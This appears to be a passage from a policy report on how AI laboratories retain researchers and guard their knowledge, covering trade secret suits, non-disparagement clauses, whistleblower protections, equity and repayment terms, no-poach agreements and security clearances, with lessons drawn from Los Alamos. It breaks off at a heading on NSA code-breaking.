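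xAI's early success against Li made the second suit harder. Since he never started at OpenAI, xAI could not argue that he had used its code there.

Proving from outside that a competitor used a trade secret is difficult in any AI case, although other technology companies have managed it. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which the self-driving car company WeRide obtained an injunction against a competitor founded by its former chief executive. The competitor had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a senior WeRide engineer left, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently so fast. In another case, the software company Autodesk pointed to bugs in a rival's product that were identical to its own. An AI laboratory could try WeRide's argument if a competitor matched a year's work in a month. But every laboratory's models improve quickly,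 and if the competitor had used the secret only to avoid a method, its product would contain no copied bug.

The largest pending dispute concerns consumer devices rather than model training. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware startup io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu (Law360, *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*). Apple later said a laptop proved that a former employee had opened and used its files for OpenAI (Washenko, 2026, *Apple adds more allegations to its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI and both men deny wrongdoing.

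In October, news outlets reported OpenAI's allegation that an employee who left for Apple had sent confidential files to a personal account and later briefed Apple's leaders on an unreleased product. Apple said it had found no evidence of this. OpenAI made the allegation within Apple's existing suit and put the number of files at "more than 100", according to *Ex-OpenAI employee gave Apple confidential information, OpenAI claims*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Canadian HR Reporter's *Open AI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026) incorrectly described a new case by OpenAI against Apple over 1,000 files.

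Also in October, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed Apple information and to have 14 employees' devices copied for examination, as Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*. OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November. Apple's case is due for trial on 19 July 2027, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

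In those counterclaims, OpenAI argues that Apple traps departing staff by encouraging them to work on their personal devices and accounts, then making it hard to separate work files from private ones when they leave. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reported OpenAI's claims that 400 people had moved from Apple and that Apple wanted to intimidate others. Apple replies that its case is about deliberate theft, not files that people kept by accident. No court has decided who is right. But an employer that can easily prove a former employee has a file can threaten people who were careless as well as those who stole, even though Lin held that possession alone is not misappropriation.

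Nearly all the evidence in these cases concerns material that someone copied. A more unusual pending case also centers on a physical record. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, faces trial in January 2027 on an accusation that he hid a recorder in a room where executives met. Judging by the cases so far, a researcher who leaves with only what they remember faces little legal risk.

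### Promises not to criticise

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the employer. It does not keep technical knowledge from rivals, but people often confuse it with a confidentiality agreement because both restrict speech. If a former researcher tells an interviewer that her old laboratory's published safety policy is weak, she has revealed no secret but may have broken a non-disparagement clause. If she tells a competitor which training method to avoid, without criticising the laboratory, she has broken only the confidentiality agreement.

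Google DeepMind staff in Britain protested in November 2026 against a lifetime non-disparagement clause. Two researchers had resigned over military work the month before, which led colleagues to check their own contracts, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026). *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the Washington Post's original report, says dozens joined an internal discussion and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. One employee said the public deserved to hear about potential harms and often had no other way to learn of them.

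Google replied that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause after people leave. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google has begun to drop the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. The headline describes the clause as a confidentiality agreement, which is a common mistake. OpenAI had faced a similar outcry in 2024, after it threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they would not sign such a promise.

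Google's assurance has some value, but a statement to a newspaper doesn't amend a contract, and later managers could decide differently. "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one employee said. The experiment with freelance recruiters supports the idea that a clause can work this way, since many of them obeyed noncompetes that the firm had secretly promised never to enforce. Google could release everyone from the old clauses in a single letter if it has no use for them.

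### What a whistleblower may disclose

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected crime or other breach of law. The immunity also covers claims under state trade secret law. It does not cover a disclosure to a journalist, or a warning about something dangerous but legal. Employers must mention the immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees from that employee.

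Most other federal protection depends on the kind of wrongdoing reported. For example, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The rule could protect a researcher who reported that her company had told investors a model passed safety tests it had failed. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also cover reports of serious AI dangers even when no law had been broken.

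California goes further in Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which protects employees who tell the authorities or a manager about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. The section has an exception for trade secrets, but the federal immunity covers some of the disclosures it excludes. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reported that a former xAI engineer has sued under California law, saying that the company fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety and bias in Grok.

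Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has also protected some warnings about lawful activity at companies that train the largest models. An employee may tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people. But the Act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who works on speeding up training and notices something alarming may have to rely on section 1102.5 instead and identify a law that the company has broken.

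Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, workers with any job title may disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, or certain other wrongs. A contract term that bars such disclosures is void, so DeepMind's clause could not lawfully prevent them.

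British law protects a warning about a danger only if the danger has happened, is happening or is "likely". In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), an appeal tribunal read "likely" in the same list of wrongs to mean more probable than not. A researcher who thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster might fail that test, however bad the disaster would be. She can make a protected warning to her employer fairly easily, but the conditions for going to a newspaper are stricter. She usually needs to have raised the matter already or to have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances.

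A DeepMind researcher who objects only to Google working for the military would probably get no help from the Act, because her objection is an opinion about a lawful contract. The non-disparagement clause could therefore still restrict what she says.

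## Equity, repayment terms and hiring pacts between employers

A California laboratory can't forbid a researcher to join a competitor, but it can arrange her pay so that she loses money by leaving. Most of that money is in unvested shares, which the employer can withhold without a court order.

The first 25% of an equity grant usually vests after a year, a wait known as the cliff (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). The rest typically vests over the next three years. Alphabet (2024) reported that its staff held 344 million unvested shares at the end of September 2024. Over the previous nine months, departing staff had forfeited or Alphabet had cancelled another 29 million, worth about $3.2 billion when granted.

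### Leaving at month 18 of 48

Suppose a laboratory gives a new researcher $4.8 million in shares that vest evenly over 48 months. It also pays her a $400,000 signing bonus, and if she leaves within two years, she must repay a portion based on the time remaining. She resigns at month 18. If the share price hasn't changed, she keeps $1.8 million in shares and gives up $3 million. She also repays $100,000 of the bonus because a quarter of the two-year period remains.

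A competitor therefore has to replace $3.1 million, but most of this costs it nothing beyond an ordinary stock grant. The researcher would have had to work another 30 months for her unvested shares. If the competitor's grant vests at the same rate, $100,000 a month, she will have recovered the $3 million by the time the old grant would have finished vesting.

The loss is much harder to cancel if the old employer's shares have risen since it hired her.

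| | Share price unchanged | Share price tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Vested shares she keeps | $1.8 million | $5.4 million |
| Unvested shares she gives up | $3.0 million | $9.0 million |
| Signing bonus she repays | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Competitor's ordinary grant over the next 30 months | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Extra the competitor must pay | $0.1 million | $6.1 million |

These figures ignore tax and assume that the competitor's share price stays flat. If she expects it to triple too, she may accept much less than $6.1 million. This helps companies that have not yet gone public. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) noted that the coming listings of OpenAI and Anthropic could offer researchers greater gains than companies that are already public.

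An employer can further discourage departures with a retention award, which pays a lump sum to anyone still employed there on a set date. If a researcher were due $2 million at month 24, a competitor hiring her at month 18 would have to cover the full amount, while one hiring her at month 25 would have nothing to cover. OpenAI gave some of its top researchers and engineers one-time bonuses in August 2025, some worth millions of dollars, after Meta tried to recruit its staff, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

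Terms that hold existing staff can also put off recruits. OpenAI cut its vesting cliff, the time employees must stay before receiving any shares, from twelve months to six in April 2025 and dropped it that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI made a similar change. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reported that OpenAI wanted new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares. OpenAI thus gave up some of its hold over its newest staff to make its offers more attractive.

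### Forfeiture and repayment

Ordinary vesting is lawful almost everywhere, because the employer withholds pay only for work that the researcher hasn't done. Some contracts also cancel shares or deferred pay that she has already earned if she joins a competitor. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, usually enforces such terms. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the state's Supreme Court let a financial firm withhold payments from former partners who had competed with it within four years of leaving. The court reasoned that the partners were free to compete if they gave up the money, so judges didn't need to ask whether the restriction was reasonable. It later applied the same reasoning outside partnerships, in a case about a plant manager's share awards.

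California treats a clause that makes employees forfeit benefits if they join a competitor as a restraint on work. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), its Supreme Court struck down a clause that ended a retired employee's pension if he worked for a competitor. The Court of Appeal in London reached a similar result in *Wyatt v Kreglinger* (1933), where a firm had promised a retiring employee a pension if he stayed out of the wool trade. An AI company could use forfeiture in place of a noncompete in much of the United States, but probably not in California.

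For contracts made since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) also bars most terms under which a worker owes money because her job has ended. An employer can no longer charge her for quitting, for replacing her or for her visa, which matters in a field that recruits from abroad.

Employers can still reclaim part of a signing bonus if they meet several conditions. They must put the repayment term in a separate agreement, tell the worker that she may consult a lawyer, and give her at least five business days to do so. They must also let her choose to receive the bonus at the end of the retention period instead, with nothing to repay. If she takes it at the start, the period can last no more than two years, and the debt must carry no interest and shrink in proportion to the time she has served. She owes it only if she quits or is fired for misconduct. The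 $400,000 bonus in the example could meet all these conditions.

This exception covers only payments "at the outset of employment". If a laboratory pays a retention bonus to a researcher in her third year and requires her to return it if she leaves, the repayment term is probably void. The laboratory can avoid this problem by promising the bonus now and paying it later. Morgan Lewis, in *California Bans Stay or Pay Employment Clauses* (2025), called the law the most comprehensive of its kind and expected many employers to change how they reward people for staying. New York legislators were considering a similar bill at the time.

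A worker can sue for her losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Losing the right to repayment would matter more to an AI company than paying such a small sum. The law doesn't mention unvested shares. A researcher who forfeits them owes nothing, so vesting seems to be allowed, although a lawyer might try to argue that the forfeiture is a "penalty" for leaving.

English judges have been more willing to enforce repayment terms. In *Steel v Spencer Road* (2023), the High Court let a recruitment firm recover a bonus from an employee who gave notice within three months of receiving it. DeepMind may therefore have more freedom in London than its parent has in California to offer researchers bonuses that they must repay if they leave.

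### OpenAI's threat to vested shares

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (2024) that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' vested shares, which employees generally assume they can keep. OpenAI's separation letter gave them 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain such Units", meaning their shares. The release included a promise never to criticise OpenAI, much like the clause that DeepMind staff protested against in 2026. In two cases OpenAI allowed only seven days. When one of those employees asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

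Another former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then warned him that he would be ineligible for its future tender offers, the occasional events at which holders of a private company's shares can sell them for cash. He would have kept shares worth a great deal on paper but had little chance of selling them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May 2024. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. But Piper found his signature on 2023 documents that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel shares or block their sale. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about how much he knew of company practices, according to Fortune (2025). Altman's signatures are stronger evidence than this accusation, because Markov had moved to Anthropic,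 a competitor.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to tell former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported that OpenAI would also stop enforcing their promises not to criticise the company or recruit its staff. It made an exception where both sides had promised not to criticise each other, which is why Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered a majority of past employees.

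OpenAI backed down, so no court decided whether the threat was lawful. A California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening vested shares was "egregious and unusual". OpenAI didn't promise to let every former employee sell their shares, but it told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it expected this to continue.

A private company that controls who may sell its shares has leverage even over people whose shares have all vested, and it could use that leverage against someone who joins a competitor. The sums can be large; *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have cashed out $14 billion. The company's leverage weakens once it lists its shares, because former staff can then sell to the public.

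### Licensing the technology and hiring the team

A large company that wants a startup's whole team can make a deal with the startup instead of outbidding it for each person. The company pays to license the startup's technology and hires the founders and many of the researchers, and the startup continues without them. The payment can be large enough to satisfy investors who would otherwise object to losing the people they backed.

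Google made such a deal with the chatbot startup Character.AI in August 2024. By Alphabet's account, it paid $2.7 billion in cash, received a non-exclusive licence and hired some of the staff. It valued the intangible assets it could identify at $413 million and recorded $2.7 billion as goodwill, the part of the price that a buyer can't assign to any separate asset. Accounting rules include the value of a hired team in goodwill, which suggests that Google was paying mainly for people. But goodwill can also include other things, so the figure isn't a price for the researchers alone.

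Character.AI's investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in its last funding round, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. The startup stopped developing its own models and switched to models that anyone could download.

In a deal of this kind, the buyer probably can't use the noncompete that California allows when a business is sold, and the deal may still face a merger review. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could review Microsoft's similar deal with the startup Inflection AI as a merger, and then cleared the deal.

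### Noam Shazeer leaves twice

The 2024 Character.AI deal required Noam Shazeer to return to Google, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Reuters. He had joined Google in 2000 and co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He left in 2021 to co-found Character.AI, frustrated that Google was slow to release a chatbot he had helped build. Kahn wrote that Shazeer is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal. In June 2026, 22 months after returning, he left for OpenAI.

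Google's money bought almost two years of Shazeer's work, including his time as co-lead of Gemini, and kept him from competitors during that time, but it didn't determine where he went next. The deal's terms aren't public, but Kahn presumed that Shazeer had served any period required for full payment. If so, he could keep the money wherever he worked, and Google needed new awards to retain him.

Kahn thought Shazeer was probably among the researchers who received Google's faster-vesting options. Faster vesting makes an award more attractive, but it leaves a researcher with less to forfeit by quitting after the first months. A few million dollars more may also not have mattered much to someone who already had hundreds of millions. According to Axios, leading researchers also weigh factors such as access to computing power, a company's chance of leading the field, and whether they trust its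 leaders to use that power responsibly.

In an announcement quoted in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026), Shazeer called his move from Google to OpenAI "a difficult decision" but gave no reason for it. He may have wanted OpenAI's shares before they reached the stock market. If so, money did influence his decision, but Google didn't offer it in the form he wanted.

### Agreements not to recruit

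Employers can avoid bidding against each other for staff by agreeing not to recruit each other's employees. In September 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to "cold call" each other's employees with job offers. Each company had made separate pacts with Apple or Google, and senior managers allegedly enforced them, according to Davis Polk's *Antitrust Division Sues Six Firms for Entering into Illegal Agreements*.

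The US Department of Justice called the hiring pacts illegal per se, as Morris, Manning & Martin's *Does Cold-Calling Curb Competition?* (2010) explained. Under that rule, a court doesn't consider whether an agreement had benefits. The companies settled at once. The settlement barred them for five years from making any agreement that "in any way" stopped anyone from competing for employees, according to AppleInsider's *US Department of Justice orders Apple to end anticompetitive deals*.

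That settlement paid the engineers nothing, so they brought a class action. Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million offer from Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel as too low, then approved a $415 million settlement in September 2015 (Koh, 2015, *In re High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*). More than 64,000 workers were to get about $5,800 each, according to Fox Business' *Judge approves $415 million settlement in suit alleging Apple, Google colluded*. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar had already agreed to pay $20 million.

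Fortune (2015) linked the no-poach pacts to California's ban on noncompetes, which left employers looking for other ways to keep their engineers. Such a pact is worse for workers than a noncompete in one respect, because a worker can refuse to sign a noncompete or ask for more money in return, but may never learn that a pact is why a competitor didn't call.

### Could partners in a common project agree not to hire its staff?

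American law is less strict about no-poach agreements that are necessary for a genuine collaboration. The 2010 settlement allowed them for joint projects if the companies put them in writing, limited them to the staff involved and set an end date. In *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), one nurse-staffing company had promised not to recruit from another that gave it work. A federal appeals court found that the promise supported their collaboration, so it weighed the effects on competition instead of condemning the promise automatically, and upheld it.

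Suppose three AI laboratories each lend 50 researchers to a two-year joint project and promise in writing not to recruit each other's researchers on the project until six months after it ends. They could argue that none would lend its best people if its partners could use the project to recruit them. A promise covering all their employees, or one with no end date, would be much harder to defend. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a California appeal court refused to enforce a consulting firm's no-hire term because it covered employees who had never worked for the client.

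The laboratories would be safer still if they promised only not to approach each other's staff, leaving researchers free to apply for jobs themselves. eBay's 2014 settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, described in *Justice Department Requires eBay to End Anticompetitive "No Poach" Hiring Agreements*, covered limits on both hiring and recruitment.

European law takes a similar approach. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included a no-poach agreement. Partners in a joint project could defend a narrower no-poach agreement if it was necessary for the project and no broader than required.

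Governments have more freedom than companies to make hiring pacts, because competition law mainly covers businesses. States could probably promise in a treaty that their ministries and government laboratories wouldn't hire each other's project staff. The US Supreme Court held in 2004 that federal antitrust law doesn't apply even to the Postal Service, since it is part of the government. Members of the European Union would have to respect their citizens' right to take jobs in other member states, a right with only a limited exception for public service.

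A treaty between governments wouldn't automatically stop private companies from hiring the project's staff. If officials only asked AI companies not to hire them, companies that agreed among themselves to comply could still face an antitrust suit, so a government would do better to pass a law. Even then, a laboratory in a country outside the project could still hire them. The treaty would mainly restrict movement between partners, who already share much of the project's knowledge.

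## Security clearances and secrecy in national laboratories

A government can choose who learns its secrets and prosecute people who pass them on. The United States has relied on these powers at its nuclear weapons laboratories since the 1940s. In December 2026, officials were also considering clearances for some staff at private AI companies, according to the Reuters story *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026).

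### How a clearance works

A person can get a US security clearance only if an employer sponsors her for a job that needs one. Before sponsoring anyone, a private company must get its own clearance, which involves a check on its foreign owners. The applicant then fills in a long form about her past homes, jobs, travel, relatives, debts and drug use. Investigators check records and interview people who know her. Officials weigh the results against thirteen guidelines on matters such as foreign ties, money troubles and crime. Recent cannabis use counts against her even if she lives in California, where it is legal.

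A clearance makes a researcher eligible to see secrets up to a certain level, but she must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the particular information for her work. The Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, issues its own clearances. The higher one, called Q, covers Top Secret material, including nuclear weapons designs.

Officials used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five or ten years but now depend mainly on automated checks of criminal, financial and other records. Staff must also report foreign travel and close foreign contacts. A clearance lapses when the job ends, but another employer with classified work can often have it restored within two years without a full new investigation, so a clearance can make it easier to change jobs.

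Officials can also refuse or withdraw a clearance, and courts rarely interfere. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a navy base that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. He lost his job in 1983 because the Navy denied him a clearance over a past drinking problem and old convictions, two of which he had left off his application. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not judge whether the denial was right. The board could check only that the job required a clearance and that the Navy had denied one and followed the proper procedure.

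The court wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". Officials may refuse one for reasons unrelated to the applicant's conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country. This matters in AI because many researchers in the field are immigrants.

Fisher (2009) argues in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* that people overread *Egan* when they cite it as support for unchecked presidential power, because the case began as a question about what Congress meant in a statute. But judges have mostly avoided disputes over clearances. Goldberg writes in *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* that the federal appeals court in Washington has never agreed to review the merits of a clearance decision, though several of its judges seem open to clarifying how *Egan* applies to constitutional claims. An employee at risk of losing a Q clearance can request a hearing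 within the Energy Department, but if she loses, she has little chance of reversing the decision in court.

A person who loses a clearance still knows the secrets they have already learned. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons laboratories, revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the first atomic bombs. The commission could only stop him from learning new secrets, and he kept his job as head of a research institute in Princeton.

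### Duties that outlast the job

Oppenheimer still had to keep the secrets he had learned. Today that duty comes mostly from the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement, or SF-312, which everyone with access to classified information must sign. Nearly 5 million people held clearances when the government last revised the form in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*.

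The SF-312 binds the signer for life unless the government releases her in writing. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must ask before disclosing it. She also agrees to give the government any money she earns from a forbidden disclosure.

Intelligence agencies go further and require staff to submit their writing for review before publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to do this, but in 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without showing it to the agency. The government did not claim the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court nevertheless ordered him to hand over his profits and submit future work for review. It reasoned that the CIA could not protect its secrets if each former officer decided alone what was safe to print. Three justices dissented, arguing that a book without secrets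 had not harmed the interest the promise was meant to protect.

Criminal law also applies to people who have not signed a nondisclosure agreement. The Espionage Act punishes various unauthorised disclosures of defence information, and a separate statute punishes disclosing classified information about codes and code-breaking. Under the Atomic Energy Act, someone who discloses nuclear weapons information to help a foreign country can go to prison for life.

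These penalties are much heavier than anything a company can threaten under a confidentiality agreement, but officials have as much trouble as companies proving that someone passed on a secret in conversation.

### Secret from the moment of creation

Congress created the category of Restricted Data for nuclear secrets in 1946. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for what the government has declassified. This data is classified automatically, whereas other information usually becomes classified only when an official decides that it should be. The category includes data created outside the government, such as a bomb design that a student works out at home.

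Howard Morland, a journalist without a clearance, tested this rule in 1979. He had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish his article. The government sued. Judge Robert Warren wrote that a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", and he forbade publication.

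The magazine appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court has decided whether the Constitution lets the government silence someone who learned a secret without its help. Morland later called the doctrine a permanent gag order on nuclear ideas, and the Energy Department has described it as "very controversial", according to Cliffipedia's *Born secret*.

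The government has applied the rule to a company at least once, in 2001, when the Energy Department classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed privately. Silex needed the government's cooperation to sell the technology in the United States, so it had good reason not to contest the decision. An AI company with large government contracts might decide not to contest classification for similar reasons.

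### Rules about the next job

None of these duties stops a laboratory employee from resigning. A physicist with a Q clearance can give notice and start work at a car company as soon as her notice period ends.

Some former intelligence staff face legal limits on their next job. In 2019 Reuters revealed that former American intelligence officers had helped the United Arab Emirates hack the phones and computers of its critics. Three of them later agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to avoid prosecution under hacking and export laws. Congress responded with a law that bars people from doing security or intelligence work for a foreign government, or a company it controls, for 30 months after they leave designated intelligence posts. For some countries, including China and Russia, the ban is permanent. People who break the law can be imprisoned for up to five years.

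That law would not stop a mathematician at the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, from joining OpenAI. It also doesn't cover most weapons scientists, because they never hold an intelligence post.

The Energy Department has a rule aimed more directly at scientists. Since 2019 it has barred its employees and contractors from joining talent programmes run by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which offer scientists money, laboratories or academic posts to bring their expertise to the sponsoring country. The rule stops a Los Alamos physicist from taking a Chinese grant while she works there, and it makes arranging her next post riskier. But it applies only during her employment, so she can resign and then join a programme without breaking it.

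### What happened to people who left Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building one, he asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to take secrets to the Soviet Union. Rotblat showed that part of it was invented, and they let him go on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He left on Christmas Eve, before the bomb was finished, and moved into medical physics.

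After the war many senior scientists went back to universities, and the government didn't try to stop them. Hans Bethe returned to Cornell and Enrico Fermi went to Chicago. Both took their knowledge of the bomb with them and later advised the laboratory, which suggests that a government can still get help from scientists it can't force to stay.

The British team's departure did more damage to American secrecy. In 1946 Congress cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation, even with Britain. But British scientists had already worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, and one of them, William Penney, led the project that built Britain's own. He and his colleagues reconstructed much of the American design from what they had learned there, and Britain tested a bomb in 1952. Because they were working for their own government, American secrecy law could do little to restrain them.

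Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British team, did the most damage. He gave the Soviet Union detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb while he was still working at Los Alamos, so a limit on his next job would not have helped, but better vetting might have. He had been a communist in Germany, and British officials knew of reports about it.

Los Alamos has also lost people to China. After a Hong Kong newspaper wrote about a "Los Alamos Club" of returning scientists without naming its members, Strider, a company that sells intelligence about foreign threats, set out to identify them. Its report, *Los Alamos to the PRC* (2022), found that at least 162 former Los Alamos scientists had returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Strider linked their later work to hypersonic weapons, warheads that penetrate deep underground, and quieter submarines.

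Only 15 of the 162 were permanent employees, 13 of whom joined Chinese talent programmes, according to International Business Times' *China Recruited Scientists From Top US Lab*. The office of Rep. Waltz, then a Republican congressman, counted 113 postdoctoral researchers and permanent employees in its letter about the findings (Office of Rep. Waltz, 2022). Together, these figures imply that 98 were postdoctoral researchers and 49 were in other roles, such as students or visitors.

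Strider identified at least one person who had held a Q clearance. Many of the others probably did unclassified research, which foreign scientists can do at a national laboratory without a clearance. They could lawfully go home and use what they had learned, just as they could have after working at a university.

The total is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have left. It averages fewer than five a year, from a laboratory that now employs more than 10,000 people. Strider did not show how many Chinese scientists stayed in the United States, or how many went home from comparable laboratories. Some would have returned for family reasons or because they couldn't get a permanent job, even if China had not recruited them.

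Strider's method probably skews its findings. Greg Levesque of Strider told Federal News Network that the company works from open sources. These make it much easier to find a scientist who wins a publicised award from a talent programme than one who joins a secret weapons institute. Strider could therefore have missed the most worrying cases and overstated the importance of talent programmes.

Even so, the report is good evidence that expertise moved to China. Strider identified Chen Shiyi, a turbulence expert who had worked at Los Alamos, as a major recruiter of others from the laboratory. A well-connected scientist can recruit former colleagues without anyone passing on a secret document. The public record can't show how much classified knowledge the scientists took with them, or whether China's weapons would have been worse without them.

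### Could the government classify training methods?

When Congress created Restricted Data, nearly everyone who knew how to build an atomic bomb had learned it in a government programme. Private companies developed the best methods for training AI models, mostly with their own money, and their staff have never signed an SF-312, the nondisclosure agreement required for access to classified information.

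Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also concern certain subjects, such as science related to national security, and an official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. A training method that Anthropic developed for its own products does not meet the first requirement, even if it would be dangerous for a rival to have it.

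If the Defense Department paid a laboratory to train a model for military use, the department could insist that the methods developed for the model be classified and that only cleared staff work on them. Methods the laboratory already used would be harder to classify. Under a 1951 law, the government can also order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, even if she developed the invention privately. But AI companies can avoid such orders by not applying for patents.

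Congress would probably have to pass something like the Atomic Energy Act for AI to impose secrecy on methods that companies develop for themselves. The law would have to define what is secret, which is harder for AI than it was for bombs. A definition as broad as "methods for training highly capable models" would cover university courses and thousands of published papers. If the law instead listed only the few techniques that give one laboratory its lead, the list would need constant revision, and spies could use it to decide what to look for. Researchers would also challenge the law under the First Amendment, and the unfinished *Progressive* case gives little guidance on who would win.

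Existing law may already cover some of what AI models produce. If a model worked out an original design for a nuclear weapon, the design could be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it, even if nobody present had a clearance. Companies that test their models for such knowledge therefore have good reason to work with the Energy Department.

### Who could get a clearance

Some AI company staff already have clearances. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for nuclear security work, with cleared OpenAI researchers advising on safety. *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*, by Jeans and Seetharaman, describes how the Pentagon was pressing leading AI companies in February 2026 to offer their tools on those networks. Engineers generally need clearances to maintain a model on a classified network, but not to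 train it on the company's own computers.

A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave AI companies another reason to employ people with clearances. It directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to share the results with developers "as appropriate". A company might therefore need someone with a clearance to learn how the government rated its model. The order did not impose licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The administration had not published the resulting framework by October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear who could see it.

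Requiring a clearance for everyone who trains a leading model would shut out much of the workforce, because foreign citizens can't normally hold one. In rare cases, the government gives a foreign citizen limited access, up to the Secret level, because it needs a skill it can't find among Americans.

The leading laboratories don't publish their staff's nationalities, so the best evidence is indirect. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those working in the United States, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, because some of these researchers have since become Americans and many people study abroad. But even a naturalised citizen might be refused a clearance because her parents live in Shanghai.

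Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, prefer vetting based on the risk each person poses, which they think would let laboratories keep recruiting the world's best researchers. Companies have started doing some of this themselves. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff and has warned investors in a filing about applicants with false identities. OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

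A company can vet a French citizen and give her access the same week, which the government's clearance system isn't built to do. But the company can't check classified intelligence files on her or send her to prison for breaking a promise of secrecy.

### The NSA and AI code-breaking

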